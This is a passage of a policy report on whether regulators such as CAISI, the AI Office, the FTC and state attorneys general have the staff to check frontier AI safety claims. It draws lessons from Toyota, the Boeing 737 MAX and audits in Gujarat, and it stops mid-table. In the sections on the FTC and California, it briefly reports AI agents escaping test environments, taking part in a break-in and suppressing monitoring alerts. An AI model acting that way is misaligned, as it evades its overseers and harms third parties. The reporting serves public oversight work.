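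In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A week earlier the president had signed an executive order that put other agencies, including the National Security Agency, in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

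The centre has published several things since then. On 17 July CAISI, as the centre was then called, released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Its joint assessment with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed soon afterwards. NIST's news page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

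But all three models were Chinese. The centre also tests American models, whose developers make most of the safety claims relevant here, but outsiders cannot see those results. They mostly couldn't before June either. The last full assessments of American models on NIST's news page seem to be the joint tests with AISI in late 2024.

The White House has also taken a more direct role in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement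 was informal.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The centre is badly placed to resist, because its main duties have no basis in statute and its director can lose the job within days. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. As long as results on American models stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found no problems with a model or found some and had to keep quiet.

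The argument for the move is that the centre had little influence while it was outside the White House. In June the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the centre had done its testing. Transformer reports that the test results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Testers who work beside the people making such decisions might at least be heard. The White House official quoted by The Information said the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

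Closeness may also bring the centre more money. Kratsios, now one of the two officials overseeing it, told Congress in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

Britain's experience suggests that closeness to government is not by itself the main problem. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the intelligence services. But AISI still publishes results that developers would probably prefer to keep out of the news, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation. This gives outsiders some evidence that its advisers' other loyalties have not silenced it. CAISI would probably be more credible if it moved to the White House and published findings on American models than if it stayed in the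 Commerce Department and did not publish them.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or neglect, though it would not necessarily protect a director from dismissal or make the test results public. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

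### Estimates of the staff needed

Most estimates of how many staff these bodies need come from people who want them to grow. None of the estimates below is based on measuring how many more unsound claims a larger staff would catch.

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of the American centre's costs. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, estimated the staff and other costs for each, checked the results against organisations such as AISI, and spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations. It estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out every task, or $26 million to run only basic evaluations. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million is close to the lower figure, but officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview.

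IFP allots $38.3 million of the $84 million to checking models, with $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Much of the rest is for support staff, computing, contractors, and work with industry and other countries. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That comparison seems weak because testing a model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one.

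Obernolte gave a rougher figure, telling the July hearing that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". A month earlier he had proposed an amendment to his bill for that amount, then withdrawn it, acknowledging that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. The bill still provides for $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Transformer says is the most that House budget rules currently allow. Congress would have to approve the money separately. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

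At IFP's cost per technical employee, $20 million would pay for at most 57 people and $100 million for about 285.

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly from other industries, to work out what governments would need for advanced AI. They concluded that a public auditor should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration. For the EU or the United States, this could mean hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They would leave some work, such as audits of company governance, to private auditors under public oversight. The comparison is useful mainly as a rough guide to scale, because an AI regulator oversees a few companies whose products change every few months, while a nuclear regulator inspects dozens of sites and a technology that changes slowly.

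In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone. Those units have 72. Voss and four colleagues from other parties wrote to the Commission again in May 2026, warning that the AI Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

A simple calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. The Commission's guidance lists four large-scale risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, hacking, and mass manipulation. If a regulator assigned 12 auditors to each risk, it would need 48 people for one model, ten more than the AI Office has in its entire safety unit.

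If those 48 people took ten weeks to review a model, about the gap between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, they would finish one version just as the next came out. The regulator would then need a separate team for each developer that released models at that pace, or 240 people for five developers.

This is an upper-end example, because successive versions have a lot in common and few reviews would keep a dozen specialists busy on every risk. METR's work at Anthropic, which took half a person-year to answer one question about one company, suggests a lower figure. One study of that size for each of the four risks would take two person-years per model.

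| Developers | Full reviews per developer each year | Effort per review | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48 people for ten weeks | 240 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 person-years | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 person-years | 12 |

The last row is close to Touzet's view of how the AI Office should work. She accepts that it has few people and wants it to concentrate them on the few companies that build the most capable models. If only three developers need close supervision, and only their two biggest releases a year need a full review, a dozen good people might be enough to do the reviews. The AI Office can also hire outside evaluators and consult its scientific panel. On this view, who the 38 staff are matters more than whether there should be 200.

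This seems right as advice on what to do first, but 12 is probably too low for the whole job. METR had a cooperative company, years of experience and no need to prepare a case that would hold up in court. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities under the Act, and some of its work arrives without warning. By October it was dealing with incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and investigators reconstructing a break-in can't review a new model at the same time.

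The safety unit may be limited more by its mix of skills than by its total of 38 staff. Divided evenly among the four risks, they would form teams of nine or ten, including managers and any non-technical staff. The division is probably uneven, since Virkkunen said the unit's technical expertise is particularly in cybersecurity. Very few of the staff may be able to judge whether a model gives a novice serious help with a bioweapon, and if one or two of them resigned, the unit could have to depend on outsiders for that question.

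## Technical staff at consumer, sector and state regulators

The AI Office and the test institutes hire people to examine AI models, but many safety claims will go to agencies that mostly deal with misleading adverts, data breaches, broadcasters or banks. Few staff at these agencies will have trained or attacked a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. It employed the equivalent of 1,224 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Congress approved 1,100 for fiscal 2026, which is 10% fewer.

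It is hard to tell how many FTC staff are technologists. The agency's budget request gives no headcount or budget for its Office of Technology. The request includes 583 consumer protection posts, of which 38 are in litigation technology and analysis and 71 in privacy and identity protection, but both groups probably include many lawyers and support staff. Technologists also work elsewhere in the agency. In the FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), the Office of Technology thanked experts in several other bureaus and divisions.

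Technologists don't seem to be the agency's hiring priority. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it needed a larger budget to pay for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

The FTC can still evaluate a simple technical claim. Workado advertised its software as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. Independent testing put the accuracy at 53%, barely better than guessing if half the texts were AI-written, and the FTC ordered Workado to stop making misleading claims. Workado had claimed a specific accuracy on a specific task, and anyone could test the product. A developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" is much harder to test.

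### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

News broke on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety incidents. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what a person familiar with the investigation told Axios. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to question executives under oath. OpenAI promised to cooperate (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

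The FTC can challenge a developer's safety claim without deciding whether the model is safe. It can act against statements likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a developer advertised that it tested dangerous models in a sealed environment but had never checked the seal, the FTC could win the case without proving how dangerous the models were.

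The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. That would require it to examine the technical evidence in much more depth.

Reading the answers will take several kinds of skill:

| Material requested | A question the FTC might ask | Who could answer it |
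|---|---|---|
| Incident records | When did the first log show that an agent had reached the internet? | A security engineer |
| Safeguards | What share of the agents' actions did the monitor see, and how many bad ones did it miss? | A machine-learning engineer and a statistician |
| Marketing | What would an ordinary customer think the company had promised? | A consumer protection lawyer |
| Privacy policies | Did the company's systems handle data as the policy said? | A lawyer working with a data engineer |

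The FTC has plenty of lawyers for the work in the third row. In the other rows, the hardest job is probably noticing what is missing from the files, such as the logs from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The FTC could hire consultants or ask CAISI for help. But CAISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and a company that expected its test results to reach an enforcement agency might share less with CAISI.

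### State attorneys general and the new state offices

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the emergency office must start publishing yearly summaries of these reports in January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. The summaries will be anonymised, so they may show how much work the two offices receive but not whether their staff are able to do it.

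Neither office has to routinely check whether companies follow their own frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This makes the law cheap to run, but an error that nobody outside the company notices is unlikely to lead to a case.

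New York is putting its RAISE Act office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to questioning companies about their internal controls. This experience should help them check whether a developer followed its procedures, but not judge whether a virology test was sound. The office has no enforcement record because the Act is not yet in force.

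### A complaint under SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

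OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model did not have it. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear.

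A lawyer can decide what the framework requires. But if OpenAI's reading is right, someone also has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, a technical question with no agreed test. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

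To settle the point, the state would need to know what the proxies measured, how hard the testers had tried and what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. Without staff who could judge this, it would have to choose which side's experts to believe. The state would probably do better to argue from the wording, which would not require measuring autonomy.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it left the public with no official answer about what the framework meant. More disputes like this seem likely. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* alleges that safety commitments across the industry tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

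### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. State officials had been asking about it since the summer. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published on 4 August, several states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm its test environment was isolated. The letter linked to articles from Reuters and Tom's Hardware, so the states were relying at least partly on the press.

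California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

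The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements to customers, a familiar subject for consumer lawyers. It also allows the state to sue over conduct that another law forbids, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. The penalty under unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. However, courts can count violations in ways that produce a high total, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

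California needs technical help to judge how serious OpenAI's undisclosed incidents were. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could be serious if the other 50 or so resembled the attack on Hugging Face, but it would matter much less if most were agents that opened a forbidden web page and stopped. California says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

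The complaint lists eight state lawyers below the attorney general. Complaints don't list engineers, so it doesn't show how much technical help the lawyers had. Much of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A state can use a company's own disclosures to build a case without testing a model. But this works best against companies that are open about their failures, and it gives them a reason to disclose less.

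### National regulators in Europe and Britain

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities mainly supervise particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Their work overlaps when a company builds such software on a frontier model and repeats the developer's claims about the model. The Act requires each country's authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and safety risks. Governments had to report on the authorities' staff and budgets to the Commission by August 2025, and must report again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the board of member states, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

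Britain has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, has said it has more than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them specialists in AI. That is more people than work in the AI Office's entire safety unit. But Ofcom's specialists also work on social media algorithms, age checks and mobile networks, and probably few have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

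### Losing and hiring technologists in Washington

American agencies used to borrow technologists from two central teams. In January 2025 the Trump administration turned one, the US Digital Service, into the home of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Dozens of the Digital Service's staff lost their jobs in February, and 21 more resigned in protest. On 1 March the administration closed the other team, 18F. Both teams had mostly built websites and other software, but their engineers could also tell officials when a contractor's claim made no sense.

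In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for terms of around two years, mainly to modernise the government's own systems. Some could presumably help with an investigation, but the partner companies at launch included OpenAI and xAI, and an engineer who hoped to join one of them afterwards would have a conflict of interest in investigating it.

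Agencies may also try to replace missing staff with AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, who said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person checking the work of its own AI tools. A regulator could also use a model to sort a company's documents, which would probably save months. But if nobody had time to check the results, the investigation would depend on a model that might come from the company under investigation.

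### Toyota and the borrowed engineers

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to borrow software experts in 2010. In August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family had died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of their Toyota-made Lexus and the car sped out of control. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals, but some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain.

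The electronic throttle came under suspicion. In these cars, a computer reads the pedal's position and sets how far the throttle opens. No cable connects the pedal to the engine.

NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, was poorly equipped to check the computer that controlled the throttle in Toyota's cars. In February 2010, congressional investigators said NHTSA officials had told them the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The Transportation Department replied that NHTSA did have some electrical engineers, but it still asked NASA for help.

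NASA's engineers spent ten months studying the circuits, exposing cars to electromagnetic interference and analysing more than 280,000 lines of software. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause for the large, sudden accelerations, but warned that this did not prove such a failure was impossible. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, nevertheless said "The verdict is in" and ruled out an electronic cause altogether.

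Other evidence also supported Toyota. NHTSA had read the data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers reported sudden acceleration, and 35 showed no braking. Many of those drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

A National Academies committee reviewed the episode in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). It thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not convincingly answer the public's questions about electronics. The committee did not expect NHTSA to employ a specialist in every part of such a fast-moving field. It recommended that the agency learn more about how carmakers design safe electronics, review the skills of its defect investigators and set up a standing panel of outside experts.

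Meanwhile, people suing Toyota had hired their own expert, Michael Barr, a specialist in software that runs inside machines. He and his colleagues spent about 18 months studying Toyota's source code, which they had to read in a guarded room without an internet connection. One of the lawsuits followed a September 2007 crash in Oklahoma, when Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped off a highway exit. Bookout was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

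Barr told the jury in October 2013 that one flipped bit in the computer's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, leaving it open. The same task ran several of the checks that should have caught the failure, so those would stop too. The plaintiffs' experts had deliberately stopped the task in a Camry. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the throttle could stay open until they took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's main memory had hardware protection against flipped bits, because Toyota had told it so.

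Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, and that nobody had shown this failure had happened in her car or in any other car on the road. Barr couldn't show it, because a flipped bit disappears when the engine is switched off. The jury nevertheless found against Toyota, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. Earlier that month a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over another death, though that case was mainly about whether the car should have had a system that lets the brakes override the throttle.

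NASA and the Oklahoma jury could both have been right. NASA was looking for a cause that would explain many complaints, while the jury had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. Barr's evidence that the software could fail dangerously seems strong, but his evidence on how often it did seems much weaker. Floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers' mistakes probably explain most of the complaints. Outside engineers can't settle the matter, because most of Barr's report is still confidential and NASA's was published with redactions.

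Borrowing NASA's engineers was better than having nobody read the code, but they had a deadline and depended on Toyota for facts about its hardware. Barr had more time and a client who wanted him to find a fault. This made him more thorough but also gave him a reason to overstate what he found. NHTSA needed a few software engineers of its own to check what Toyota told NASA, to tell LaHood that he was claiming more than NASA had found, and to judge Barr's evidence after NASA's work had ended.

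An AI regulator that borrowed experts would need such people even more, because nobody can yet read a model's weights line by line, the way Barr read code to find the task that failed.

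## Relying on company delegates, private auditors and expert panels

The US car safety regulator borrowed NASA's engineers for ten months to investigate Toyota. Many regulators rely on outside judgement permanently. They can let some of a company's own employees act on their behalf, require the company to have a private audit, or consult a panel of scientists.

| | Company delegates | Private auditors | Expert panels |
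|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | the company, sometimes with the regulator's approval | usually the company | the regulator or government |
| Who pays them | the company | usually the company | the public, if anyone |
| What they may see | nearly everything in their own field | what the contract or the law allows | mostly what the regulator passes on |
| Who checks their work | the regulator's engineers | an accreditation body or a second auditor, if there is one | the regulator, which can ignore their advice |

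Delegates see the most, but their careers depend on the company. Panel members have the least to lose by criticising a company, but they may never see its internal records. Private auditors' access and independence can vary widely, depending on who hires them and what the law lets them see.

### Which audits a public body should do itself

Stein and colleagues, whose staffing estimate came from a comparison of nine auditing regimes, used the same comparison to work out which audits a public body should do itself. The regimes, eight American and one European, cover aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, two kinds of financial audit, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The method has three steps:

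1. *Decide how critical the audit is.* An audit is more critical if the risk is severe or poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor will handle sensitive information. A company should pick its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. *Ask who can do the work efficiently.* This depends on how many audits are needed and how rare the skills are. A large number of routine audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need secret information.
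3. *Choose the type of auditor that fits the first two answers.* Critical audits in small numbers should go to a public body or to experts it appoints.

For advanced AI, this gives roughly the following division:

| Audit | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Did staff follow the safety framework? | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security | Could an outsider steal the weights? | Mostly private auditors, with public bodies handling the most sensitive parts |
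| Standard tests through ordinary access | How does the model score on a set of virology questions? | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Tests that need a model's internals or deal with threats to national security | How much can the model help with a weapon once its safeguards are off? | A public body or experts it appoints |

A public body could probably manage the last row because few companies build such models. It also doesn't have to do every part of an audit. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, the plant's staff help collect the evidence, but public officials judge it.

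The method is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The study compares how the nine regimes divide the work but doesn't measure which ones catch the most errors. It assumes that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the risk. Some of its measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public concern about a danger.

Another difficulty is that a public body can be responsible for a decision while company employees do nearly all the work behind it. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, yet the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites official data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

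### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

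On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

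American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under a programme the agency created in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of employees who check on the FAA's behalf whether an aircraft meets the rules. The programme reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who did this work.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, or about one for every 60 delegates, and six of those engineers were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of these staff were new to the work. The engineers also had certification tasks of their own.

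The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated that too.

As a result, the FAA had a poor understanding of MCAS when it approved the aircraft:

- *Its power.* Boeing had designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, about four times as far. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version.
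- *Its inputs and limits.* Boeing scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. An FAA engineer who read those documents would not have learned key details such as which signals MCAS used.
- *The danger if pilots were slow.* In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.
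- *The need for training.* The draft pilots' manual mentioned MCAS, but the final version did not. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was therefore not fully aware of the system.

Boeing may have told some FAA staff more in briefings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review team could not see what they contained. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems right, though it is easier to say after two crashes. An independent engineer with a clear description of MCAS could have asked what would happen if its one sensor failed.

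In 2016, one of Boeing's delegates raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which later contributed to the crashes. He did not pass them on to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, delegates were supposed to try to resolve a problem internally first, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency. In a company survey that November, 39% of delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure".

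Hiring more FAA engineers would not have solved all of this. The House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republican members called it "partisan". But the staffing figures and most of the findings about what the FAA didn't know come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members had no stake in that dispute.

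### The case for delegation, and the reforms

Aviation regulators around the world use delegates because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft far better than officials can. The FAA has used them for more than 50 years. Replacing Boeing's delegates one for one would have required the FAA to expand its Boeing oversight office more than thirtyfold. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe if the regulator supervises it properly.

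Defenders also point to the safety record. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said there had been one passenger death in the United States in ten years and 90 million flights. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole works well, but the figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes.

The delegate's warning in 2016 supports arguments both for and against relying on delegates. He knew enough to spot the problem, but the FAA never heard about it. This suggests that the best remedy is to protect delegates and let them report directly to the regulator.

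In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve individual delegates. The Act protects delegates' right to contact the agency and forbids managers to interfere with their work. Before delegating certain safety decisions, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how people will react.

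Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they detect a problem. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress found that a reorganisation had made retaliation against Boeing's delegates harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA restored some of the powers it had taken away, letting Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks, with the agency issuing them in the other weeks.

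AI regulators don't seem to use delegates yet. If they did, some of a developer's safety staff would have a legal duty to report problems to the regulator, which could expose errors that no outsider would find. But the AI Office's small safety unit would need enough engineers to notice when a delegate had missed a problem or failed to report it.

### Private auditors in Illinois and Gujarat

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says are the first required by any state's law. How useful they are will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors. In most audit systems, the audited company chooses its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing customers.

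Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had this problem with its pollution audits. Since 1996 it had required its most polluting factories to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

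But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly didn't use them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four changes:

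- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

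To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. Average emissions at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

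Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives and not simply from better auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without rechecks, for instance, might only have given auditors more money for the same false reports.

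### What carries over to AI

Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would be fairly easy to copy. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but if only a handful of auditors were qualified, each would still expect to audit the same developers again. An auditor might also go easy on a company that could later offer consulting work or a job.

Rechecks are harder because there are so few AI developers. If five developers each had one audit a year, rechecking 20% of the audits would mean one a year, and a dishonest auditor would usually go undetected. Rechecking some of the results within every audit would be better. If ten of an audit's 100 test results were false, a second team that repeated 20 of the 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false result.

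This works only for results that someone can repeat. A second team can rerun an attack on the classifiers or check again for services missing from the logs. It can't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is really "very low" the way the colleges in Gujarat could measure smoke and wastewater. If auditors were paid according to the repeatable results, they might put too little effort into the judgements that matter most.

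Honest audits also need to be backed by penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI developer that faced no penalty for failing an audit would have less reason to make its models safer, though publishing the result could put some pressure on it.

### Proposals for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system much like the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI developers and assign auditors to audits. The government would oversee the clearinghouse, and private firms would do the audits. The proposal is partly a response to Supreme Court decisions that, in the federation's view, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

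Neutral assignment is the best part of this plan, and the worst is that developers would opt in to paying the fees. If that made the whole system voluntary, a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, whereas Gujarat's factories had to accept the auditor they were given. A law like Illinois's could close this gap by requiring developers to use an auditor the clearinghouse assigns.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, concentrate on how far readers can trust an audit once somebody has done it. The work comes from AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, with co-authors from many other organisations. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

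| Level | What it involves | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of today's practice, which still relies heavily on what the company provides | Recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
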